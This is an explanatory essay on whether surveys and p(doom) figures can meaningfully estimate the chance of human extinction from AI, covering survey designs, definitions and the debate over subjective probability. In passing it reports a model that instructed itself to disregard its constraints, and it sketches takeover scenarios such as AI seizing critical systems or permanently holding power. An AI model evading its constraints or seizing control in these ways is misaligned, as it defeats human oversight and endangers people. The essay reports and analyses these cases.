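# Can Expert Surveys Measure the Probability of Human Extinction from AI?

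## Where the published probabilities of AI extinction come from

Some people who build AI think a future system could kill every human being. Since 2016, survey organisers, forecasting groups and journalists have asked AI researchers and others how likely that is, and the answers have ranged from almost impossible to almost certain. A person's estimate is called their p(doom), short for "probability of doom". According to l-express.ca, the term seems to date from 2009, when a Boston programmer used it. For years it circulated mainly among AI researchers and people worried about their work. Harford (2026) observed in *The problem with P(doom)* that it had suddenly gone mainstream by September 2026.

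On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage at which a model is trained on vast quantities of data. He wrote on X that both firms were gambling with people's lives, and that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Fortune (2026) reported that the post had more than 150 million views within two days.

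Coxon gave no probability, but Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the work of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend) at Anthropic, replied with one: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes the rest of the reply, which narrowed the claim considerably. Hubinger thinks present models carry little risk, but worries that AI systems that improve themselves could lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Hubinger also said that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning such a system.

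The next day the BBC asked Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on machine learning, about the figure. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that he said 10% did not seem unreasonable and that it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%, but also that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. These remarks seem hard to reconcile, because someone with no way to estimate a quantity presumably has little reason to prefer 10% to 1%.

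*辛顿回怼黄仁勋*, a Chinese technology column from DoNews, reports that Hinton explained the number differently in an October interview with the Guardian. He said he meant it as a warning that the risk is serious, not as a prediction, and compared it to a 10% chance of a car rolling over, which would keep anyone from getting in. In the same interview he put the chance at 10% to 20% over the next few decades, whereas the BBC had asked about one decade. Anyone who treats the 10% as a measurement would have to explain why the extra decades add so little.

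The figures became even less accurate when other people repeated them. Hubinger's 10% estimate covers the decade ending in 2036. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted the post correctly but then restated it as a 10% chance by 2030, and the summary above the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* gave the period as "this decade". A summary in The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) attributed Hubinger's personal estimate to Anthropic, and l-express.ca attributed it to Coxon. Changing the end date to 2030 more than doubles the implied annual risk, from about 1% if the 10% is spread evenly over ten years to about 2.4% if it is spread over the time that remained until the end of 2030.

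### What the figures are probabilities of

Extinction, the plainest of the outcomes, means that everyone dies. Nate Soares insists on this literal meaning, down to the last person, in Vesti.bg's *Наистина ли изкуственият интелект ще убие всички ни?*, a Bulgarian article on how it might happen. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill us all.

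An existential catastrophe includes extinction and any comparably permanent and severe loss of humanity's future, such as a world in which people survive but AI systems permanently hold all the power. A global catastrophe is defined only by the number of deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs several of the projects described below, sets the threshold at about 10% of the world's population within a fixed period, or some 830 million people today. People who give a p(doom) usually mean the probability of an existential catastrophe, but they often don't define the term or specify a date.

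These outcomes overlap without lining up. A sudden extinction would be both an existential and a global catastrophe. The Black Death may have killed a tenth of the people then alive, which puts it near the threshold for a global catastrophe, and humanity recovered. A bloodless and permanent AI takeover would be an existential catastrophe with no mass death at all. So for one person, thinking about sudden extinction from one cause by one date:

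- P(extinction) ≤ P(existential catastrophe)
- P(extinction) ≤ P(global catastrophe)

Either of the two right-hand quantities could be larger. A similar rule applies to dates, since the chance of something happening by 2100 cannot be smaller than the chance of it happening by 2050. People compare published figures with different wording, but very little can be inferred from such comparisons beyond these rules.

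The most widely repeated example comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. When an interviewer asked for his p(doom) in September 2025, he said he hated the term and then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). A year later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reported this as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. It compared that figure with an expert estimate of 2% by 2050 for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, as evidence that forecasts vary wildly. Forecasts may well vary wildly, but Amodei's probability of extinction could be far below 25%, in which case much of the gap comes from differences in wording.

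Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, called Hubinger's figure close to the 10% that a typical machine learning researcher gave in a 2022 survey. The surveyed researchers were estimating the chance of extinction or similarly severe outcomes, with no ten-year limit, so the similar numbers reflect very different levels of alarm. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* went further, describing Hinton's 10%, Hubinger's figure, a range from Amodei for "civilizational catastrophe" and another writer's near-certainty as "different numbers on the same claim". Deccan Chronicle's November 2026 headline, *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns*, did not specify which outcome the 50% referred to.

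### How people arrive at a number

The most common source is an individual's statement in an interview or a post, and each speaker uses whatever definition they have in mind. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports estimates of 99.99% from Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, and about 20% from Elon Musk. It also cites the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who gave no figure but said that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

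A mass survey sends the same questionnaire to many researchers, who answer alone. AI Impacts, a research group, has run one called the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) more than once. The result is a distribution of answers, usually a broad one. In a survey that Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, dates to December 2024, the median researcher gave a 10% probability of extinction or extreme disempowerment, while a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more.

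The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. In it, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records on short-range questions, mostly about world affairs) went through four stages of forecasting, argument and revision, with rewards for accuracy and persuasive reasoning. The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public new questions in waves. The institute can score the short-range answers as the forecast dates arrive.

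In a Delphi study, experts rate each risk anonymously over several rounds, reading their peers' reasons and revising their ratings as they go. Anonymity is meant to weaken the influence of famous names and majorities. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study in which MIT researchers took 272 experts through three such rounds in late 2025.

The newest method uses AI models instead of human forecasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), launched in September 2026, four leading AI models each search the web, read what they find and submit probabilities with a short rationale. The institute repeats the exercise weekly and publishes the median.

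Each method comes with its own idea of the event. The MIT researchers counted as catastrophic anything that causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A million deaths is roughly what road crashes cause every year, and less than a eight-hundredth of the toll in LEAP and AIRO. With outcomes and dates attached, some of the best-known figures look like this:

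| Who | Outcome | By when | Figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | within a decade | above 10% | Hindustan Times |
| Hinton, October 2026 | human extinction from AI | next few decades | 10–20% | DoNews |
| Amodei | things go "really, really badly" | no date | 25% | Axios |
| LEAP experts | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | 2050 | 2% (median) | Forecasting Research Institute |
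| AIRO models | AI catastrophe killing at least 10% of people | 2050 | 6% (median) | Forecasting Research Institute |
| MIT Delphi panel | a million deaths, $100 billion or comparable damage | 2030 | above 10% for 18 of 24 risks | IDM |

### Whom the pollsters ask

The choice of respondents can matter as much as the wording. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-only meeting for leading figures in the study of existential risk, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Fifty-nine agreed to have their answers published. The median was 25%. Nine people gave 70% or more, which pulled the mean up to 34%. Half of the answers were between 14% and 50%, and nobody answered below 5%.

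People get invited to such a meeting because they work on existential risk, and many took up that work because they already thought the risk was large. The organisers acknowledged this when they published the results. One critic also complained that the guest list favoured a single cluster of opinion, and that the organisers had recommended memos by some of that cluster's most prominent members before polling the attendees. The survey's author replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, but did not have full data to show it.

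The respondents also disagreed about what the question meant. One put extinction below 10% and saw most of the danger in disempowerment. Another would not call it disempowerment if humans of today's kind were gone but human preferences still had a major influence on the future. The median of 25% therefore combines different opinions about the future with different opinions about what "disempowerment" means.

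Nine months later the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and experts in the Nordic countries a similar question. It asked whether advanced AI would, before 2050, cause human extinction or a comparable permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Their opinions were split, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, a Swedish summary of the results. The highest answers, between 60% and 80%, came from three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence for a catastrophe very weak. Still others said too little is known to make an estimate.

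Some of the contrast with the Summit must come from the date, since a 2050 deadline leaves out fifty years that the Summit's question included. The date does not explain the refusals. A respondent who thinks that no figure is warranted has taken a position on what the poll is meant to measure, but that position can't be entered into a median. A newspaper can report it in words, but a survey organiser who publishes only the average of the numbers received will leave it out, and readers will see more agreement that the question has an answer than the respondents expressed.

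### Frequency and degree of belief

The dispute over these figures is partly an older dispute about what a probability is. One view is that a probability is a frequency, meaning how often something happens in a long run of similar cases. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) gives the example of a car insurer, which looks at past accidents among drivers in the same city, narrows the group by age or type of car, and sets its prices accordingly. HuffPost's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη θα μας αφανίσει;*, a Greek article on the same problem, makes a cruder estimate for the whole world, dividing more than a million road deaths a year by some eight billion people to get a yearly risk of about 0.01%. The figure is a poor guide to any particular driver's risk, but anyone can check it against next year's deaths.

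On the other reading, a probability expresses how strongly someone believes something. A football fan who sincerely gives Arsenal a 20% chance of winning this season's Champions League would, roughly, pay up to 20p for a ticket worth £1 if Arsenal win. The number doesn't describe a long run of identical seasons, because this season happens only once. Two fans can read the same team news and settle on different numbers without either having miscounted anything. Their numbers are still open to criticism, because over hundreds of predictions the events a good forecaster puts at 20% should happen about one time in five.

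A probability of AI extinction has to be a degree of belief, since there are no past cases to count. Unlike a football fan's probability, it can't be backed by a meaningful bet, because nobody would be alive to collect if humanity died out. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting accuracy, taught forecasters to predict something measurable, set a deadline and wait, but Harford notes that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is human extinction.

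A degree of belief can still be used in a calculation like any other number. The mathematician Timothy Gowers does this in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) when discussing whether mathematicians should work on AI safety. If they could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be 0.001 × 8.3 billion, or more than eight million. The arithmetic is correct on either interpretation of probability, but whether the result should influence anyone's decision depends on where the 0.1 came from.

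### Three positions

Narayanan and Kapoor, both computer scientists, argue that the published numbers are guesses without a method. They say that no set of past cases resembles AI extinction closely enough to provide a rate, and that no theory is reliable enough to derive one. They object to governments acting on these forecasts, but not to forecasting itself, and Narayanan advises LEAP. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, was blunter, saying that Hinton's figure rests on neither science nor research.

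Defenders reply that people routinely and legitimately put numbers on one-off events, and that a government that refuses to name a probability still acts on an unstated one. Gowers's calculation depends on something like this being true. A Bloomberg article, which Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* summarises in Greek, similarly argues that nobody knows whether AI will kill us all, but that the Forecasting Research Institute's panels are the best attempt at an answer that its writers know of.

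Others would rather model how a catastrophe would happen. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Vesti.bg that a scientific claim must be possible to prove or disprove. The claim that AI could kill everyone is hard to test. A biologist can comment on each step of a more specific claim, such as that AI could design a lethal virus, get someone to make it, and spread it to everyone.

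The disagreement turns on a handful of questions:

- How can anyone estimate the rate of something that has never happened?
- Do survey answers report what respondents believe, or do they depend on how the organisers ask and on who bothers to reply?
- Does a good record on short-range questions show whose estimate of extinction to trust?
- Why do informed people who have heard each other's arguments stay so far apart?
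- What may a government do on the strength of such a number, and at whose expense?

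## The case that the numbers are guesses without a method

In July 2024 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton published a long argument against letting governments rely on these figures. It appeared in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, named after their term for AI that does not and cannot do what its sellers promise. They have since renamed the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, after a 2025 essay in which they grouped AI with electricity, the car and the internet (Thompson, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, 2026). In autumn 2026 they reposted the 2024 piece and added in a new preface that the estimates had become no more rigorous since.

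In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) imagine announcing an 80% chance that aliens will land on Earth within ten years. Nobody would take the figure seriously without seeing their evidence. They think people forget to ask for the evidence behind AI risk estimates because most probabilities people encounter, such as those in weather forecasts, come from a tested method.

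Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster has only three known ways to convince a sceptic. Induction means counting how often similar things have happened. Deduction means working the number out from a reliable theory. Subjective estimation means using the forecaster's own judgement, which in practice the sceptic has to take on trust. They conclude that none of these methods supports any published probability of human extinction from AI.

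### What they do not object to

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that existing estimates of extinction risk from AI are unreliable and lack justification, although that could in theory change. They largely agree with the blogger Scott Alexander that nothing is wrong in principle with giving a probability to a unique event, and they do not object to academics estimating extinction risk or companies planning around such estimates. They think the numbers are misleading, but they do not accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone.

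Narayanan and Kapoor would like to see more forecasts of AI milestones, provided the outcome is clear. On the forecasting site Metaculus, more than 1,300 people had together put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that estimate, but the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in maths, physics and computer science, and they thought this too weak a test to be much use to a government.

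Other critics object to anyone stating a probability at all. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) argues that stating one implies expertise, and that no established field has a record of predicting extinctions caused by AI. Most non-technical people, including journalists, hear 10% from Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, and assume it is an expert estimate. Shendruk likewise complains that the figure sounds scientific, as if Hubinger knew something other people don't.

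According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand inside an AI lab for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. A listener may therefore mistake an admission of ignorance for a measurement. Clearer labelling might prevent that mistake, but it wouldn't satisfy Narayanan and Kapoor, because the number would still be a guess.

### Counting past cases

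Narayanan and Kapoor place reference classes (the sets of past cases used to estimate a base rate) on a spectrum of quality. Past coin tosses are a very good guide to the next one. Estimates of car accidents might shift by 20% or so depending on which drivers the analyst counts, which insurers can tolerate.

Political events are harder to match to past cases. When Greece looked likely to leave the euro in 2015, no country had ever done so. Tetlock pointed out that a forecaster could still compare it to failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this may work in geopolitics, but they think AI extinction is far more unusual than anything Tetlock had in mind.

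People have proposed animal extinctions as a reference class for human extinction, the industrial revolution for the economic upheaval AI might bring, and accidents that killed many people for a global catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main things forecasters are unsure about. This seems right about these candidates. The fossil record, for example, may show how often species die out, but it includes no extinctions caused by technology the species had built.

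Narayanan and Kapoor also write that the lack of a reference class is "a matter of degree, not kind". This concession probably weakens their argument more than they admit. If similarity comes in degrees, a poor reference class should give a very wide range of probabilities instead of none, and they offer no rule for when a range is too wide to use. An insurer can tolerate an error of 20%, while someone deciding whether to fund a research programme might tolerate an error of a factor of ten. Narayanan and Kapoor judge that human extinction from AI is too unlike past events for any reference class to be useful. They may be right, but that judgement is an intuition, and they say the choice of a reference class is also based on intuition.

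There are more relevant events to count now than in 2024. Harford notes that AIRO's questions start with losses of a billion pounds or a thousand lives, which we can observe and from which we might learn something about larger risks. Small failures of control are also accumulating. Scripps News reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed more cases of its models misbehaving, including one in which an unreleased model instructed itself to disregard its normal constraints. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that a tally of such incidents is weak evidence about extinction without a theory connecting the two.

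### Working the number out from a theory

Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate a deduced probability with the Conan Doyle story *The Adventure of the Six Napoleons*, in which Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds. Holmes has realised that the man is searching for a jewel inside one of six busts of Napoleon, and that neither he nor the suspect knows which one. Everything else about the suspect's behaviour is predictable, so Holmes can calculate the probability exactly. Among real extinction risks, they accept only asteroid impacts as a partial parallel, since much of the estimate comes from physics.

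With AI, the unknowns are technological progress and how people will govern it, and nobody has a theory of either that would produce a probability. Some researchers have tried to predict how much computing power artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly anything a human mind can) would need. They assume it would need about as many computations as a human brain performs, and then make further assumptions about how many that is. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this much shakier than the asteroid work. Even a correct answer would only help predict when such AI might arrive, not whether anyone could control it.

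Heidy Khlaaf told Scripps News that science requires claims to be open to disproof "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments". Hubinger's 10% estimate would have trouble meeting that requirement, because humanity's survival to 2036 would be compatible with 10%, 1% or 50%. A single outcome can't refute a 10% chance of rain either, but a weather forecaster can point to thousands of earlier forecasts and to a theory of the atmosphere whose parts other people can test.

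Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, wants something similar for AI. He says legislation needs a chain of physical evidence and measurable consequences. Nate Soares thinks such details are irrelevant, because an AI that had improved itself far beyond human ability would find methods no human can imagine. He thinks showing that each known method is difficult therefore proves little. Xing calls this kind of argument "handwaving".

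Soares has a point, since anyone can predict that a beginner will lose to a chess grandmaster without predicting the moves. But that prediction draws on many recorded games, and nobody has ever competed against a superintelligence. His argument also covers only what would happen if AI systems escaped, had goals that more computers would help them achieve, and did not care about us. Someone still has to estimate how likely those conditions are.

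A better theory might not remove the guesswork either. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that any overall judgement of a risk must allow for errors in the assessment itself, and that this allowance is often the largest factor when the risk is improbable and the consequences are huge. Narayanan and Kapoor agree and add that no model can calculate the probability that it is wrong. Forecasters who follow Bostrom's advice will therefore always have to guess to some extent. The same must be true of asteroid estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor accept, so their objection to the AI estimates must be that guesswork makes up nearly the whole number.

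### What forecasters gave as their reasons

Without induction or deduction, forecasters can only offer their own judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the results "feelings dressed up as numbers". They say a subjective estimate still needs past cases or a theory behind it, but the forecaster doesn't have to explain what they are. XPT participants did have to explain their forecasts, so Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the written reasons. They found no quantitative models, especially of what would happen once powerful AI existed, only the kind of speculation that anyone might offer. For example, an AI might persuade people to hand over critical systems, cool the planet because computers run better in the cold, or look for its resources in space and leave us alone.

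Hadshar, who summarised these reasons with the Forecasting Research Institute, quotes enough of them for readers to check this description. One team did write that a bank of servers would want lower global temperatures, but mistakenly listed this among the arguments for a lower forecast. Another team asked why an AI would confine itself to Earth when far more resources exist elsewhere.

Some of the reasoning was more concrete. The tournament counted any fall in the population below 5,000 as extinction, and one team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand in uncontacted tribes. The same team also cited an earlier forecasting contest in which people had underestimated progress on most AI benchmarks but overestimated it on the only one related to safety. These facts bear on the question, but they don't yield a percentage. Uncontacted tribes make extinction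 harder to bring about, but a forecaster can't work out from their existence whether to write 0.4% or 0.04%.

In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, describes some debates in which an expert would cite a book by the philosopher Toby Ord as the basis for a forecast. A superforecaster would answer that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence, and the discussion would go no further. But a participant who commented on Hadshar's summary recalled that about an eighth of their group had put their own numbers into a step-by-step model of AI catastrophe by the researcher Joe Carlsmith. So "no models" is slightly too strong, although those numbers were presumably judgements as well.

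It is also unclear whose judgement should count. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* reports a point from Marcus, a prominent AI sceptic, that most AI insiders who expect doom know very little about the fields where they imagine it starting. Herbert Lin, a Stanford scholar who studies nuclear risk, told Scripps News much the same about AI people's knowledge of nuclear weapons. This is a stronger objection to posts by lab employees than to the XPT, which also recruited specialists in other catastrophic risks.

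Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that averaging many forecasts makes them more reliable here, because the forecasters may share the same biases and none of them has a sound basis for a forecast. They say policymakers should ignore surveys that only collect researchers' numbers and publish the aggregate. They are less critical of the XPT because it published its reasoning. *Is it so much to ask*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes from someone who normally believes aggregate forecasts but could find no reliable one for existential risk.

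### What the forecasts are for

Harford asks what anyone hopes to achieve by making such a forecast. Some people make predictions as small talk, and others to get attention. Predictions can also build a reputation, as they did for Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster who advertised his successes heavily even though his methods worked poorly. Harford also tells of an astrologer who saved himself when Louis XI of France planned to execute him, by predicting that his own death would come three days before the king's.

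Other forecasts are meant to help with decisions, but accuracy may not be enough to make them useful. Harford cites a manufacturer of mainframe computers whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but gave little thought to what kind of machine would provide it. They could have forecast demand perfectly and still been surprised by laptops and games consoles. A correct p(doom) could be just as unhelpful, because a government couldn't use it to decide whether to worry about laboratories, power grids or the AI companies themselves.

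Harford wonders whether the ritual exchange of p(doom)s is a good way to start serious conversations about AI or to avoid them. Hinton later described his own 10% as a warning, not a prediction, which suggests that giving a number can at least be an attempt to start one. Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer people to give the warning in words. They think experts are turning vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. They strongly disagree with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but they praise it for being blunt and not using a number.

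### Why the figures might be too high

Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest that the guesses skew high. Many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and their colleagues reinforce that belief. Someone who thinks a technology is that powerful can reasonably fear that it will do great harm. Among people who work on AI safety, they add, a high p(doom) has become a sign of identity and commitment. They also suspect that forecasting attracts worried people, because the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long been interested in existential risk.

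There is some evidence of selection in the XPT. A commenter on Hadshar's summary cited the tournament's report as showing that 42% of the experts had attended effective altruism meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also gave much higher estimates of AI risk. This is consistent with selection, but studying the subject could also make people both more worried and more likely to attend. And 9% is rather low to support the suspicion that the movement has shaped superforecasters' views.

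Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the XPT participants most concerned about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future, but not for the near future, when their forecasts could soon be checked. These participants also overestimated how worried other people were. Karger and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with people looking for evidence that confirms their views when the risk of embarrassment is remote. The pattern is suggestive, but someone who sincerely believes that AI becomes dangerous only after some future threshold would also make ordinary short-range forecasts and alarming long-range ones.

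Forecasters may also anchor on earlier estimates. The XPT could not wait until 2100 to score its long-range questions, so it rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that participants in future tournaments will start from the published medians and adjust them slightly, so that estimates converge without new evidence. Something similar may already have happened in 2022. According to a commenter on Hadshar's summary, the background material listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of them exactly 5%.

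Anchors can also hold estimates down. One participant, who put the risk of AI extinction at 22%, suspected that many others saw Ord's 10% and a similar figure from Carlsmith as the "doomer" position and did not want to look even crazier by going higher.

Narayanan and Kapoor's remaining argument concerns the scoring of forecasts. Under the logarithmic rule that Metaculus uses, a forecaster who gives an event a probability of zero suffers an infinite penalty if it happens. They infer that someone with only a vague idea of the risk will rationally report the high end of the range. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that the true risk is 0.01% and a 10% chance that it is 1%. The rule rewards reporting the mean:

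0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.109%

The right number to report is 0.109%, although it is about eleven times the risk the forecaster considers most likely. If the forecaster's beliefs are sound, the event will happen in about 0.109% of such cases. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a note that the rule rewards the mean, and suggest that the median may be closer to what people ordinarily call a true belief. Even if it is, a decision-maker who used the median would leave out most of the risk.

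### Why they might be too low

The forecasters may also have misjudged AI itself. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examined the 38 of 172 XPT questions whose outcomes are now known. Participants had underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off than the experts. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2100 more than quadrupled when the organisers asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. If their timelines were too slow, that mistake probably helped make their extinction estimates low.

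Selection could also have lowered the experts' figures. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the most worried experts may have declined to spend some 50 hours on a forecasting exercise because they were busy trying to reduce the risks. Three superforecasters turned him down because they did not think the risks were real, which would have raised that group's figures. He refused to assume that the true probability lies between the two groups' estimates.

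Incentives may also have affected the answers. Prizes, like bets, can't reward a correct forecast of extinction, and experts may prefer modest numbers to protect their reputations. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* raises both concerns. Nobody seems to have measured how much any of these pressures raised or lowered the answers. Narayanan and Kapoor have good reason to distrust the figures, but much weaker reason to think they are too high.

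### Low estimates have the same problem

If no method supports an estimate of 10%, none supports an estimate of one in a million either. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this. They say the superforecasters' low figures may also be vast overestimates and that we can't know. But they decline to examine why forecasters might underestimate the risk. Their reason is that people are using high estimates to argue for restrictions on AI, so the burden of proof falls on those estimates. That may be a good rule for deciding who must justify a policy, but it isn't evidence of how large the risk is.

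Low estimates are also ambiguous, because some may assume that people will act to reduce the risk. A reader of Hanania observed that some optimistic forecasters must be assuming that governments will ban or seriously curb the technology, and that nobody can then use their forecasts to argue against regulation. A comment on the Narayanan and Kapoor essay adds that asteroid risk has a natural baseline, which is what would happen if nobody tried to deflect one, but that AI risk has none, because companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making them sell. A probability of AI extinction therefore includes a guess about how hard people will try to prevent it, and few forecasters state that guess.

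Narayanan and Kapoor use some numbers of their own. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described a p(doom) of 15% as optimistic, they remarked that this was about a thousand times higher than anything they would call techno-optimist, which implies a threshold of roughly 0.015%. They also write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A commenter asked how they could know that if the uncertainty is as deep as they say. They prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the same commenter asked whether those policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high.

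## The case that unprecedented events can be given useful probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a unique event can have a probability, but many other people don't, so defenders of the published figures usually begin by arguing that it can. They rely on the degree-of-belief view of probability, which the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed independently between the wars. Ramsey (1926), in *Truth and Probability*, and de Finetti (1937), in *La prévision*, measured the strength of a person's belief by the bets that person would accept.

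### Belief as a betting price

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* restates de Finetti's definition in terms of prices. Someone has a 5% degree of belief in an event if 5p is the price at which they would either buy or sell a ticket that pays £1 if it happens. They must be willing to do both because someone who only bought tickets could name a price well below what they thought the ticket was worth.

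Nobody could collect on a bet that humans will go extinct, so it is hard to infer how probable people think extinction is from the bets they would accept. Some philosophers avoid this problem by asking what price a person thinks would favour neither side, whether or not they would place the bet.

Bets can also test whether someone's beliefs are consistent. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by 2040, but only a 3% chance that it will do so by 2050. These can't both be right, because any catastrophe that happens by 2040 has also happened by 2050. A bookmaker can exploit the mistake by selling the forecaster a ticket that pays £1 if the catastrophe happens by 2040, for 5p, and buying from the forecaster a ticket that pays £1 if it happens by 2050, for 3p. The forecaster thinks both prices are fair, but will lose at least 2p whatever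 happens.

| What happens | 2040 ticket (bought) | 2050 ticket (sold) | Net price paid | Forecaster's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2040 | +£1 | −£1 | −2p | −2p |
| AI catastrophe between 2041 and 2050 | 0 | −£1 | −2p | −£1.02 |
| No AI catastrophe by 2050 | 0 | 0 | −2p | −2p |

A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, one can be constructed against anyone whose betting prices break the rules of probability. Two mathematicians proved in 1955 that, under some restrictions on the bets, nobody can construct a Dutch book against a person whose prices obey those rules. De Finetti called beliefs coherent if they do not expose a person to a Dutch book.

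The loss is hypothetical, since the forecaster could refuse to bet or might never meet a clever bookmaker. Ramsey seems to have been more interested in the inconsistency that makes it possible. He wrote that the choices of someone with incoherent beliefs would depend on how the options were presented, "which would be absurd".

Coherence doesn't make a forecast accurate. The forecaster in the example could fix the problem by raising the 2050 figure to 6%, but 0.005% by 2040 and 0.006% by 2050 would be just as coherent, and so would 90% and 95%. *Interpretations of Probability* points out that a coherent person could even be certain that a particular sentence rules the universe. *Dutch Book Arguments* therefore offers some help in reasoning about AI extinction with probabilities, but it can't show whether 10% is a better estimate than 0.01%. *On de Finetti’s instrumentalist philosophy of probability*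 reports that physicists and forensic scientists, among others, suspect that subjective probability means "anything goes".

### Numbers instead of words

Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (Astral Codex Ten) makes a more practical case. Alexander imagines that several space agencies hire experts to judge whether people can reach Mars by 2050. The experts think it very unlikely, but the same phrase would also describe reaching Pluto by then, or the Andromeda Galaxy, which would require new physics. They could keep inventing phrases for different degrees of unlikelihood, or they could say that the chance of reaching Mars is 5%.

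*Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes how President Kennedy asked the joint chiefs of staff in 1961 about a plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. The chiefs thought the plan had roughly a 30% chance of success and wrote that it had "a fair chance". The general who drafted the report expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy apparently thought it meant something better, and he approved the invasion, which failed.

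People who dislike percentages often say that they suggest more precision than anyone has. Mellers and colleagues tested this by rounding superforecasters' predictions to the nearest 10%. The rounded predictions were less accurate, so the extra digits contained information. However, *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) explains that the organisers deliberately chose questions about events that seemed between 10% and 90% likely. The rounding result therefore doesn't show that anyone can tell a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk, which is the sort of difference that separates many estimates of AI extinction.

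Alexander also rejects the idea that a probability should reveal how much its author knows. The probability of heads is 50% for a fair coin, for a coin that someone suspects is biased without knowing which way, and for an unknown process whose two outcomes are randomly labelled "heads" and "tails". He says anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports a figure can ask. He accepts that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about Mars, but he thinks a number is still the clearest way to report a lightly held opinion.

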